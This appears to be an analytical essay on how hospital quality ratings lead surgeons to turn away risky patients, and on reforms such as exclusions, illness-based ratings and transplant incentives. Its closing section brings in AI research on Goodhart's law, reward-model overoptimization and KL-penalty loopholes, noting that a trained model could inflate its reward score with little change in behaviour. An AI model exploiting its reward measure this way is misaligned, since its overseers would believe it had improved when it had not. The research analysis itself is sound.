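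Wang, Bates and colleagues prove that the regret is at most twice the hidden heterogeneity, meaning how far the surgeon's extra information can move a patient's expected untreated outcome away from the agency's estimate. Call the largest such gap γ. The argument takes three steps:

- For any policy, the reward per patient differs from the true gain by at most γ, so the best policy's reward is at most γ below its true gain.
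- The surgeon's chosen policy has a reward at least as high as that.
- The chosen policy's true gain is at most γ below its own reward, and so at most 2γ below the best policy's gain.

Researchers in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, call the same quantity unobserved heterogeneity. They worry that patients who look alike in the data differ in ways that affect their outcomes. In this model, the surgeon can see those differences and use them.

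The bound can be very loose. In the example, γ is 32.9 percentage points, for the gravest group, so the bound allows a loss of up to 66 points per patient. The actual loss is 26 lives among 400 patients, or 6.5 points. In this simple setting, γ alone is a valid bound. The surgeon makes the wrong decision about a patient only when the treated outcome lies between the true untreated outcome and the estimate of it, so the loss can't be larger than the estimate's error.

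One well-chosen fact can make a large difference. If the hospital recorded only which patients were in the gravest group, the estimates would be 50% for them and 93.8% for everybody else. The surgeon would then operate on all 400 and save 35 lives, one fewer than the best possible result.

Giving the agency other facts about patients can do harm. Wang, Bates and colleagues ran simulations with records of horses with colic, a painful gut disorder that vets sometimes treat with surgery, and with records from a randomised trial of stroke treatments. Because patients in the trial were assigned to treatments by chance, the two groups should have been alike at the start. On the stroke data, the total treatment effect was a worse measure than the average treated outcome when the agency had little information about patients. In one case, giving the agency demographic data made matters worse.

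The first result makes sense because a surgeon judged on the average treated outcome operates on very few people, which limits the harm. Suppose that surgery caused one extra death per 100 patients in each of the three healthier groups, and that the agency still used 82.9% for everyone. A surgeon rewarded for the total effect would operate on all three groups and cause three extra deaths, while one judged on the average would operate only on the healthiest group and cause one.

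Another invented example shows how demographic data can backfire. Each row again has 100 patients, and the agency can record age but not severity.

| Patients | Survive without surgery (%) | Survive with surgery (%) | Estimate ignoring age (%) | Estimate using age (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, mild | 96 | 97 | 75 | 90 |
| Young, severe | 84 | 88 | 75 | 90 |
| Old, mild | 80 | 70 | 75 | 60 |
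| Old, severe | 40 | 30 | 75 | 60 |

Surgery helps the young patients and harms the old ones. If the agency uses a single survival estimate of 75% for everybody, the surgeon operates on all the young patients and none of the old ones, which is right. If the agency adjusts the estimate for age, the surgeon refuses the severe young patients, because their 88% chance of survival is below the agency's 90% estimate, and operates on the mild old ones, because their 70% chance is above its 60% estimate. Those two mistakes lead to 14 more deaths.

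The estimates themselves improved. Their average error fell from 17.5 points to 13, and their largest error fell from 35 to 20, which lowered the 2γ bound from 70 points to 40. The crude estimate had worked by luck. More data should usually help, but a more accurate baseline won't necessarily produce better decisions, so an agency would be wise to simulate the decisions before changing the formula.

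### Where would the untreated outcomes come from?

Hospitals know what happened to the patients they didn't operate on, but those patients aren't a fair sample, because doctors had reasons for not operating. At the Manchester hospital, for instance, the patients surgeons turned down were sicker than the ones they accepted.

Small errors in estimating survival without surgery can reverse a decision. In the four-group example, 99.5% of the healthiest patients survive without surgery. If the untreated ones in the records happened to be frailer, and the agency put the figure at 98%, operating on this group would appear to save half a life per 100 patients when it actually causes one extra death. If the untreated patients on record in the mild group were the ones who hardly needed surgery, an estimate of 98.5% instead of 97% would make a useful operation look harmful. The estimates for the gravest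 group could be out by 20 points without changing the right decision. This kind of measure is therefore more reliable where surgery does the most good than in borderline cases.

Randomised trials avoid the problem of doctors choosing whom to treat, but they usually give averages for broad groups. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) takes two such averages as given, the outcome if doctors treated everybody and the outcome if they treated nobody, and compares the results of doctors' actual choices with both. In the four-group example, this comparison would show that patients of the surgeon with the 1.5% death rate do worse than if nobody had surgery, and that the surgeon who treats only the gravest patients does worse than one who treats everyone.

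Comparing individual doctors this way also requires an assumption about which patients go to which doctors. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* describes how this could fail. Patients who would benefit from treatment might be more likely to go to academic medical centres, where doctors with more recent training might also treat more aggressively. The aggressive approach would then look better than it would be for patients in general.

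If the measure succeeded, the agency would also lose its source of new data for the baseline. Once every surgeon operated on all patients in the three groups that benefit, there would be no new records of how such patients fare without surgery. The agency would have to rely on old records, and as drugs and other treatments improved, the baseline would increasingly underestimate survival without surgery. Surgery would then get credit for survival that it no longer added.

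### Costs, fees and fear of bad luck

The basic model has no treatment costs. If an operation costs $40,000, saving a life costs $160,000 in the gravest group, $400,000 in the serious group and $4 million in the mild group. An agency that thought $4 million too high could subtract a charge from the reward for each operation. A charge equal to the reward for saving two lives per 100 operations, for example, would lead surgeons to stop operating on the mild group and continue with the other two.

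The surgeon's own finances matter as well. If the reward is worth α for each life saved and the provider makes a profit of f on each operation, the provider will operate whenever

ατ + f > 0

If surgery is profitable, the provider will also operate on some patients whom it harms. Kolstad put the profit on a bypass at $6,900, shared between surgeon and hospital. If a provider kept all of it, the reward would have to be worth more than $690,000 per life to prevent operations on the healthiest group, where τ is −1%.

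Providers can also spend money to improve their skill, which the model leaves out because it treats each provider's results for a given type of patient as fixed. In *Hospital report cards*, Chen and Sivey (2021) model two hospitals that compete for patients at regulated prices and can improve their published scores either by making costly improvements in quality or by selecting patients. Under a total-effect reward with a sound baseline, refusing a patient who would benefit no longer raises the score, so hospitals lose that cheaper option but can still raise their scores by improving quality. Whether they pay for those improvements depends on how much the reward is worth to them.

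The model also assumes that providers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about their expected reward and not about how much it might vary. Dranove and colleagues thought fear of bad luck was one of the reasons to avoid sick patients, and the total treatment effect doesn't remove it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula can show what happens. A patient's outcome has variance μ₁(1 − μ₁), so a surgeon with risk aversion r accepts the patient if

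ατ > ½rα²μ₁(1 − μ₁)

Dividing the treatment effect by the variance gives 0.5 for the mild group, 2.1 for the serious group and 1.3 for the gravest. The surgeon accepts a group only if its figure is above ½rα. As risk aversion increases, the surgeon first stops operating on the mild group, which matters little. The gravest group is next, although it has by far the most to gain, and the serious group is last.

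Raising α has the same effect as raising r. An agency might want a large reward to outweigh the profit on needless operations, but a large reward also gives a nervous surgeon more reason to refuse the sickest patients. Spreading the reward over a whole department or several years would make it depend less on each surgeon's luck.

### Scores that combine several measures

Agencies usually track many measures and often reduce them to a star rating or a single number. In *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) ask when it is safe to reward such a summary. They mention that Pacificare gave hospitals incentives to perform certain procedures in 2003, and that several measures outside the scheme then got worse.

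They set two standards. The stricter, which they call improvement, requires that whenever a hospital's scores rise, none of the underlying measures gets worse. The weaker, optimality, requires only that a hospital with the best attainable score cannot improve one measure without making another worse.

A weighted average meets the weaker standard as long as every weight is positive. If a hospital could improve one measure without worsening the others, its score would rise, so it can't already have the best score it could achieve.

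The same average generally fails the stricter standard. If two measures have equal weight and a hospital gains two points on one but loses one point on the other, its score goes up although one measure got worse. Changing the weights only changes which trade-offs raise the score. On a graph of changes in the two measures, those that raise a weighted average fill half the plane, while those that worsen neither measure fill a quarter, so some changes that raise the average must worsen one of the measures.

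The number of scores an agency needs to publish depends on how the measures are related. If death rates from pneumonia and COVID-19 always rise and fall together, publishing either one is enough. But if a hospital can reduce pneumonia deaths only by overusing antibiotics, the agency has to publish both pneumonia deaths and antibiotic use.

Kabra and colleagues find that when there are more measures, allowing negative weights can reduce the number of scores an agency needs. In one of their examples, the first and third of four measures always add up to the same total as the second and fourth. The agency needs four scores if it allows only positive weights, but three if it also allows negative ones. With negative weights, however, one of a hospital's scores could fall even though the hospital improved on every measure. This would be hard to explain to the staff, and Medicare prefers scores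 that can't fall in this way.

Even total welfare fails the stricter standard, because moving an hour of operating time from mildly ill patients to the most severely ill saves lives overall but leaves the mildly ill slightly worse off. An agency willing to count every life equally can accept this trade and reward one number. The extra scores are for agencies that don't want hospitals to make such trades on their own.

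No set of weights can bring in what the agency doesn't measure, such as the fate of patients whom surgeons turned away.

### Using an imperfect score more carefully

Fong assumes that risk adjustment will never be perfect, and looks for the best way to use results that surgeons can inflate. In her model a surgeon is either good or bad and knows which, and the only reward is being allowed to go on practising. Avoiding risky patients improves either surgeon's results, but it improves the bad surgeon's more. Patients are harmed when a good surgeon avoids them, but they benefit when a bad surgeon does, because they are better off with another surgeon or another treatment.

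The best scheme for a surgeon who claims to be good keeps a running score. A surgeon with a low score is in what Fong calls the "hot seat", where each result moves the score a lot. With a higher score, the surgeon gets the "benefit of the doubt" and each result moves it less. The surgeon loses the licence to operate if the score falls to the bottom. If it reaches the top, the surgeon gets tenure and the scoring stops.

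Even a good surgeon who cares only about patients avoids risky ones when a low score threatens the surgeon's career. Refusing them does harm now, but it helps the surgeon stay in practice and treat others later. With a high score, the same surgeon accepts everyone. A scheme that was always strict, as an annual ranking is, would keep good surgeons cautious for longer than necessary.

Fong's numerical examples illustrate how much such a scheme could achieve. In her base case, where half the surgeons are good, the scheme closes 42% of the gap between having no evaluation and the ideal. That rises to 64% if a good surgeon who accepts everyone still gets better results than a bad one who avoids risky patients. It drops to about 22% in a case where bad surgeons lose a lot by avoiding patients and good ones lose little. The percentages depend on parameters she chose for illustration, but even the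 best possible scheme doesn't close the whole gap in any of these cases.

Making a score harder to manipulate doesn't always reduce manipulation either. Gans and Kominers (2026) find in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that it can backfire when scores determine prices. People trust the score more, which makes a high score worth more and gives those being scored a stronger reason to inflate it. When scores only decide who gets a fixed number of places, trust doesn't affect the incentive, and making the score harder to manipulate always reduces manipulation on average. A surgeon's rating could work either way, depending on whether insurers pay more for a better score or only admit the top few surgeons to their networks.

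Fong's scheme differs sharply from a report card in two ways. Patients learn nothing about a surgeon's score unless the surgeon loses the licence. And if weak surgeons can improve, the best scheme gives them a fixed period of supervised practice without counting their results, because scoring them would only give them a reason to choose their patients.

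## Which changes to the rules reduced the harm?

In 2006 New York stopped counting some of its most dangerous angioplasties, and doctors there then treated more patients in shock. Two research teams disagreed about whether the change helped, because treatment was becoming more common in other states too. Other reforms have a stronger argument behind them but less evidence. Each is based on an explanation of why doctors turn patients away, so its results also test that explanation.

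### Leaving out the riskiest patients

Angioplasty ratings combine patients with very different risks. Zimmet's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* puts the death rate at about 0.6% after a planned angioplasty and more than 40% for patients in cardiogenic shock. New York left shock patients out of its ratings as a trial in 2006 and 2007, and permanently from 2008. If fear of the ratings had been stopping doctors from treating these patients, angioplasties for them should then have risen faster in New York than elsewhere.

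*Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) matched heart attack patients in shock in New York with similar patients in Michigan, which didn't publish death rates. The table shows the percentage who had an angioplasty.

| | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2011 | Total rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 | 9.6 |
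| Michigan | 41.2 | 52.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 |

The rate in New York rose by almost a third, but it rose by more in Michigan, so this comparison provides no evidence that the exclusion helped. The study had only 1,063 patients from each state. If they were spread evenly over the ten years, the difference of −7.0 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so a small benefit is still possible. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results.

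McCabe and colleagues used statewide records for 2002 to 2012 and found the opposite. Zimmet reports that a New York patient in shock was 28% more likely to have an angioplasty after the change than before it, while the increase in four comparison states was 9%. At New York's starting rate of 30.5%, the difference between those increases amounts to about 6 extra angioplasties per 100 patients. One of the four states was Massachusetts, which had begun to publish its own angioplasty deaths and had seen treatment of the sickest patients stop rising. Including it would have made New York's increase look larger by comparison, though probably not by much, since California, another of the four, has far more patients.

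Deaths fell by more than the extra angioplasties can explain. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital dropped by 24% in New York and 9% in the comparison states, according to *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (Clark, 2016). Since 47.1% of New York's shock patients had been dying, the difference comes to about 7 deaths per 100 patients, which is more than 6 extra angioplasties could prevent. Other care may have improved. Hospitals may also have started recording shock in less ill patients, because patients recorded as being in shock could no longer damage anyone's rating.

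There is some evidence that doctors worked to get patients excluded. To exclude a patient, a hospital has to show that the case meets the state's strict definition of shock. One way is right heart catheterisation, a test that measures pressures inside the heart. The test was becoming less common among heart attack patients overall, but Bangalore and colleagues found that more shock patients had it after the rule changed. Some of them may have needed it anyway, but if others had it only so that they could be excluded, the reform replaced one distortion with a milder one.

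Both teams found that shock patients in New York were still less likely to have an angioplasty than those elsewhere, and both suggested that the ratings still made doctors reluctant. The definition of shock could be part of the reason. Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017) describes the exclusion as covering only refractory shock, which persists despite treatment, so patients in less severe shock still counted towards the ratings. But both studies begin in 2002, about a decade after New York's first ratings, so the gap may be older than the ratings.

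Excluding shock patients made little difference to most doctors' scores. A study reported by Healio recalculated New York's ratings with all shock patients included and again with all of them excluded. Adjusted death rates under these alternatives had a correlation with the official rates of 0.99 for doctors and 0.92 for hospitals. For most doctors, risk adjustment evidently already accounted for the added risk of treating these patients. The choice of rule mattered more for doctors with unusually high or low rates. Of the doctors whose rate was unusual under one version of the exclusion, 10% to 15% did not have an unusual rate under the other. Cardiologists can't know in advance which of them will be in that group, which may be why they fear these cases more than the averages justify.

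A similar change in 2010 had no visible effect. New York began to leave some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest out of its ratings. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) compared 5,619 cardiac arrest patients there with about 20,800 in other states. New York patients were 21% less likely than the others to have an angioplasty before the change and 18% less likely afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their death rate didn't improve relative to other states either. Either the ratings weren't the main reason for the gap, or the exclusion was too narrow to reassure doctors who had to decide within minutes.

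Massachusetts relies more on case-by-case review. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Adult Percutaneous Coronary Intervention FY14 Annual Report* (2016) sets out two categories for high-risk patients. "Compassionate use" patients, such as those receiving cardiac massage when the angioplasty begins, stay in the ratings, but the model adjusts for their extra risk. "Exceptional risk" cases come out of the ratings if a committee agrees that the patient had an extreme risk the model does not account for, and that angioplasty was the best or only way to improve the patient's chance of survival.

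The second condition concerns whether treatment was likely to help, which the death rate doesn't measure. Under the rules, a cardiologist whose own diagnostic test caused the emergency can't claim either category. Few cases qualify as exceptional. In the year to September 2014, hospitals submitted 11 and the committee accepted 2, in a state with more than 12,000 angioplasty admissions. The committee accepted 78% of the 143 compassionate-use claims. A doctor deciding whether to treat a dying patient could therefore reasonably expect some allowance in the model but had little reason to expect the case to be removed.

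### Rating the illness instead of the operation

Excluding patients from the published death rates removes the reward for refusing them, but it also removes any public record of how well doctors treat them. Dranove and colleagues instead suggested counting everyone who has the illness, whether or not they have the operation.

The earlier example of 100 diabetic patients shows why this should work. Suppose other hospitals operate on all such patients, so the model predicts 4.0 deaths among the 100.

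| What the hospital does | Ratio for operated patients | Ratio for all 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Operates on everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Operates on everyone, with a quarter less risk | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Refuses the 20 severe patients, 25% of whom then die | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Refuses the 20 severe patients, 5% of whom then die | 0.50 | 0.65 |

When the rating counts every death, with or without surgery, refusing severe patients improves a hospital's score only if it helps the patients. If every hospital refused them, the model would come to predict 6.6 deaths, and the ratio of the first hospital to operate on them again would fall to 0.61. Under a rating of surgery alone, operating on them again doubled the surgeon's ratio. For a fixed group of patients, counting every death ranks a hospital's decisions in the same order as the total treatment effect does, and the agency doesn't have to estimate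 how anyone would have fared without surgery.

The main drawback is that surgical skill has little effect on the score. Cutting the death rate from bypass surgery by one percentage point lowers the heart attack death rate by only about 0.16 points. In a hospital with 400 heart attack patients a year, of whom 12% die, chance alone gives the rate a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Although surgeons would have little to gain from refusing patients, the score would also do little to reward better surgery.

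The rating also has to be based on an illness whose patients are counted whether or not the surgeon operates. This works well for heart attacks, but a rating of heart attack care would leave out most of the patients a bypass surgeon might refuse.

There is little evidence from places that published ratings by illness. California and Wisconsin saw no clear change in who had surgery, as one would expect if ratings by illness gave no reason to refuse patients. But California's ratings took effect only in 1994, the last year of Dranove and colleagues' data, and doctors may have paid little attention to either state's ratings, in which case these results don't test the idea.

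Cleveland's scheme and Medicare's website both rated hospitals by illness, and both had little measurable effect on deaths. A study by Baker and colleagues, summarised by Campanella and colleagues, found that Cleveland hospitals with unusually good or bad ratings changed no differently from the others. Neither scheme had switched from rating an operation to rating an illness, so we can't tell from them whether a switch would bring refused patients back. The results do suggest that rating illnesses won't improve care much unless hospitals have a stronger reason to respond.

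Cost need not be much of an obstacle. Normand and Shahian describe studies of heart attacks and heart failure that compared hospital ratings based on insurance claims with ratings based on medical records. The medical records were better at predicting which patients would die, but both gave hospitals similar ratings.

### Rating hospitals instead of named doctors

If surgeons avoid sick patients because a few unlucky deaths could ruin them, publishing death rates only for hospitals should help. One death raises the rate of a hospital with 500 operations by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1 percentage point for a surgeon with 100.

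Massachusetts publishes angioplasty results for hospitals but not for individual doctors, and its experience suggests that this isn't enough. Treatment of the sickest patients there still fell behind other states after publication began. Doctors in Boston told a reporter they feared colleagues might decide against an angioplasty to protect the hospital's reputation, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Mass. General rethinks when to do angioplasties*. Frederic Resnic, who ran the catheterisation unit at one of the city's hospitals, described "a terrible conflict" between a patient with a slim chance of survival and the consequences for the doctor and the hospital.

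Doctors in Massachusetts still face personal risk, because the state analyses each cardiologist's results. If a committee has serious concerns about a doctor with a high death rate, the committee tells the hospital department and the licensing board. Avoidance might have been worse if the state had published doctors' names, but we can't tell by comparing Massachusetts with New York, because the two states differ in many other ways.

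Leivaditis and colleagues want ratings to encourage shared accountability and clinical experts to interpret them. Massachusetts has tried a version of this. In the 2014 figures, Boston Medical Center had significantly more deaths than expected among patients who were in shock or had a severe heart attack. The state ordered an independent review of the deaths, and the reviewers found no problems with the quality of care. They may have missed something, but the case shows how a hospital can get a bad rating even when experts find no fault in its care. The review gave the hospital some protection against bad luck, though the bad rating was still published.

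Broad categories, such as the one to three stars that STS awards, also make a single death matter less than it would in a published ranking, where any death could move a hospital down. Suppose a hospital does 400 bypass operations and the model predicts 6 deaths. A standard test would call the hospital significantly worse than expected only if it had 12 or more deaths. The hospital's chance of a bad rating would be about 2%, and accepting a patient whose risk is 15 percentage points higher than the model predicts would raise it by only about a third of a percentage point.

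Rating hospitals in categories puts the most pressure on those near a boundary. A hospital that has already had 11 deaths may have far more to lose by accepting the same patient than one further from the boundary, and may become very cautious for the rest of the year. Most hospitals are safely in the middle category, so their staff gain little from improving.

Britain's switch from publishing heart surgery death rates by surgeon to publishing them by hospital unit could directly test whether surgeons avoid fewer patients when they aren't named. The test would need records of everyone referred for surgery, including patients whom surgeons turned down. In England, the bowel cancer study found no sign that surgeons avoided patients when their names were first published, so removing names there may not change much.

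### Rewarding transplants as well as survival

Kidney transplant centres can refuse organs as well as patients, and a centre judged on survival has a reason to refuse both. Suppose a centre does 100 transplants and 95 of the kidneys still work a year later. It could also use another 20 kidneys in poorer condition, of which 16 would still work after a year. Accepting them would give 16 more people a working kidney but lower the centre's success rate from 95% to 92.5%.

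In 2019, Medicare stopped requiring established transplant centres to meet standards for one-year survival to keep its approval. About a third of the transplantable kidneys recovered each year still go unused, according to AIR's *The Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Evaluation* (2026). Removing the penalty doesn't seem to have been enough, which suggests that fear of losing approval was not the main reason centres refused kidneys, though some of the unused kidneys may have been too risky for any patient.

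Transplant centres differ widely in their willingness to accept suboptimal kidneys from deceased donors. *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys* covers 193 centres over almost three years. The typical centre accepted 7.2% of the suboptimal donors it was offered. For donors whose blood tests indicated poor kidney function, the odds of acceptance were typically 2.86 times as high at the more willing of two randomly chosen centres. Because centres vary this much, paying them to do more transplants could change many decisions.

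In July 2025 Medicare began such a scheme, the six-year Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) model. It pays or charges hospitals according to their performance, including how many transplants they do. It also tracks graft survival, which CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions* defines as the number of working grafts divided by all the transplants a hospital has done since the scheme began. In the example, the 20 extra kidneys would still lower this figure, so the reward for volume has to outweigh that loss. The reward could also encourage too many transplants, since it pays for a transplant even if the patient would have done as well on dialysis.

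The scheme should give much better evidence than New York's report cards did, because hospitals were selected at random and had to take part. According to the law firm Benesch, Medicare chose roughly a hundred hospitals, about half of those eligible. If the old reward for survival was limiting transplants, the chosen hospitals should accept more kidneys than the others. AIR only announced its evaluation in July 2026, so it is too early to say whether they have.

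Comparing the chosen hospitals with the others could still mislead evaluators, because hospitals compete for the same kidneys. The chosen hospitals could do more transplants by taking organs that others would have used, so the total number of kidneys wasted is a better test than the difference between the two groups. Medicare's changes to eligibility and risk adjustment from the second year, described in CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update*, could also mislead evaluators. They can limit the resulting error by comparing the groups of hospitals as Medicare originally drew them, including any hospitals that later leave.

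An earlier Medicare scheme for kidney patients increased the number who started dialysis in the recommended way by 31% in 2023, and the use of home dialysis by 10%. But its incentive payments raised Medicare's net spending by $304.8 million, according to McNulty (2026), in *Nephrologists Weigh Wins, Losses From 5 Years of Value-Based Kidney Care*.

### A target that seems to have saved lives

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the requirement to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for every patient who had waited too long, more than twice the average payment for treating one. Some managers lost their jobs over missed targets. Many departments installed software that alerted staff as the limit approached, and a medical student complained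 that it lit up patients' names after three hours.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied the target's effects using the large spike in the number of patients who left the emergency department just before four hours. It estimated what the distribution of waits would have looked like without the spike, then compared the treatment and survival of affected patients with what the rest of the distribution predicted. It couldn't compare hospitals with and without the target, because the target applied to all of them and nobody had kept systematic records of waits beforehand.

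The target shortened affected patients' time in the department by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%. For patients whose time it cut from over four hours to under four, the average reduction was 59 minutes. Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3%, mainly because many more patients had died of other causes by then. The journal version (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) gives the same estimates for waiting times and 30-day deaths.

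Staff also met the target in ways that did patients little good. They admitted more people to wards, where the extra patients received so little care that Gruber and colleagues describe the admissions as placeholders to stop the clock. These admissions raised government payments to hospitals for inpatients by about 5%. Doctors also ordered more tests in the emergency department.

The extra admissions don't seem to explain the lower death rate. The target's effect on admissions varied with how crowded the wards were, but its effects on waits and deaths hardly did. The reductions in waits and deaths both varied with how ill patients were. Most of the fall in deaths was in conditions where rapid treatment is known to help. In a summary on VoxEU, the researchers caution that these comparisons between groups aren't causal.

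The 14% figure is reliable only if staff didn't choose which patients to hurry based on their chances of survival. The recorded characteristics of the patients they hurried barely differed from those of the rest, but doctors may notice things that the records leave out, as heart surgeons do. A study of more than 5 million patients in England also suggests that long waits are dangerous. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. But delays tend to be longest when hospitals are under the most strain, so the waits may not have caused all of those deaths.

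The four-hour target differs from a surgical death rate mainly in how people can improve the number. Emergency staff can't easily turn patients away, and everyone who arrives counts. Their most obvious response is to treat people sooner, which helps patients as well as the score and so meets Baker's condition for a good target. Even the placeholder admissions mostly wasted money, whereas a patient can die if a surgeon refuses to operate in order to protect a death rate. Waiting times also don't have to be adjusted for how ill the patients are.

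The target works less well for a patient who has already waited more than four hours. That patient counts as one failure whether the wait ends after five hours or twelve, so staff who care only about the score have reason to first treat someone who can still be seen within the limit. A penalty that grew with every extra hour would keep up the pressure to treat the patients who have waited longest.

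## How hard can a flawed measure be optimised before it fails?

A flawed measure can withstand a lot of optimisation if its errors are random and rarely extreme. It fails much sooner if a few errors are enormous, or if it omits things people value that compete for resources with the things it measures. Researchers in artificial intelligence have done most of the recent work on these limits, because software can search through far more options than any hospital can.

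### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal into four kinds.

Regressional failure happens because selecting on a proxy also selects for its errors. A patient who picks the surgeon with the lowest death rate in the state probably gets someone who is both skilled and lucky.

In extremal failure, the usual relationship between proxy and goal doesn't hold at extreme scores. Lower death rates generally go with better surgery, but a surgeon with a rate near zero may operate mainly on people who hardly need surgery.

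Causal failure occurs when a regulator's own intervention raises a measure without improving the care it is meant to reflect. Hospitals that do many bypass operations have slightly better results, perhaps partly because good results attract referrals. If a state ordered every hospital to do more operations, surgery would not necessarily improve.

Adversarial failure involves someone else with different goals, such as a surgeon who refuses patients whose extra risk isn't recorded. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, an agent whose regulator rewards a metric pursues its old goal plus the metric. This fairly describes a surgeon who cares about patients and, once death rates are published, also about the rating.

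*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. Both points apply to surgery. Refusing patients and inventing diagnoses are both adversarial, but they need different remedies. Regressional failure is easy to calculate, but it can happen without anyone changing their behaviour.

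### Errors that are rarely extreme

Suppose a score M is the true value G plus an error Z. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. Among candidates who score m, the expected true value is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of a top score is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version.

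For surgeons, the formula is only approximate, because deaths are counts. Suppose true death rates vary around 3% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Over 100 operations, luck adds a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so differences in true rates make up about 26% of the variance in observed rates. Surgeons whose observed rate is 2 points below average would then have a true rate about half a point below average, on average. With 1,000 operations each, the true rate would be a little over 1.5 points below.

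The next table shows what happens when someone picks the highest scorer from a larger and larger group, with both variances equal to 1.

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | True value with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The winner's score exaggerates more as the group grows, but the true value also keeps rising. Selecting harder never backfires here.

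*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, since an analyst can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Here, the analyst multiplies each score by the fraction in the formula. This can change the ranking only if surgeons have different caseloads. With the figures above, a surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations is probably about 0.4 points better than average, while one with 8 deaths in 500 is probably about 0.9 points better.

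### Errors that are occasionally enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never ten times their usual size. Very large errors are much more likely when the distribution is heavy-tailed, as it is for financial returns, and the highest scores may then come mostly from those errors.

In an invented example, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each score is the true value plus an error. The error is always at least 0.05, and the chance that it exceeds a larger number x is (0.05/x)³. Most errors are small, and the score's correlation with the true value is 0.99.

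| Who is chosen | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.94 |
| Top 4% | 0.96 |
| Top 1 in 160 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 4,500 | 0.75 |
| Top 1 in 710,000 | 0.56 |

Among candidates who score above a threshold m of at least 1.05, the average true value is m/(2m − 1), which falls towards 0.5 as m rises. In the limit, choosing the highest scores is no better than choosing at random. If the errors were normal with the same spread, the average would keep rising towards 1.

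El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several such cases. They call the law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it does harm. The results in this table all assume that the error is independent of the true value.

| True value | Error | Effect of selecting ever higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The score gradually stops distinguishing among those chosen, but extremely slowly |
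| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The true value stops improving but doesn't fall |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law with finite variance | The true value rises, then falls |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Higher scores come to indicate lower true values |

For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit of choosing no fewer than the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99. Choosing only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their approximation would allow choosing one candidate in about 50 billion. The heavy-tailed rule looks too cautious for the invented example, where the best cut-off was the top 4% and serious losses came only with far stricter selection.

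Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about choosing everything above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of what is chosen returns to the overall average, so all the gain disappears. The theorem assumes that:

- the error and the true value are independent, and the true value has a finite average;
- the error is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost entirely responsible;
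- very high true values are rarer than equally large errors, by a factor that grows faster than the threshold itself.

They also prove that harder optimisation can raise the expected true value without limit. This holds if true values have no upper bound, the error is independent of them, and the error's chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with its chance of exceeding t as t grows.

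Another of their theorems concerns a common safeguard in training language models. Developers penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and they usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Q(x) is the original probability of an output x, and P(x) is the new one. If the original scores are heavy-tailed, a new behaviour can have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original. This holds even without independence.

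Producing an extreme score very occasionally can raise the average score with little change in behaviour. Suppose the original chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100 adds at least 10 to the average, at a KL distance of about 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but at a KL distance of only about 0.0003. If very high true values are rare enough, such a small change in behaviour can hardly improve the average true value. The theorem shows that this behaviour exists, but training won't necessarily produce it.

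Optimising a flawed measure can fail even when its errors are normally distributed, if the size of the errors depends on the true value. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone else has none. Nearly all the highest scores belong to this middle group, so the expected true value levels off at 1 as scores rise. Surgeons with few operations have the noisiest death rates, so if the best surgeons are also the busiest, the most extreme ratings will tend to go to less skilled surgeons with small caseloads.

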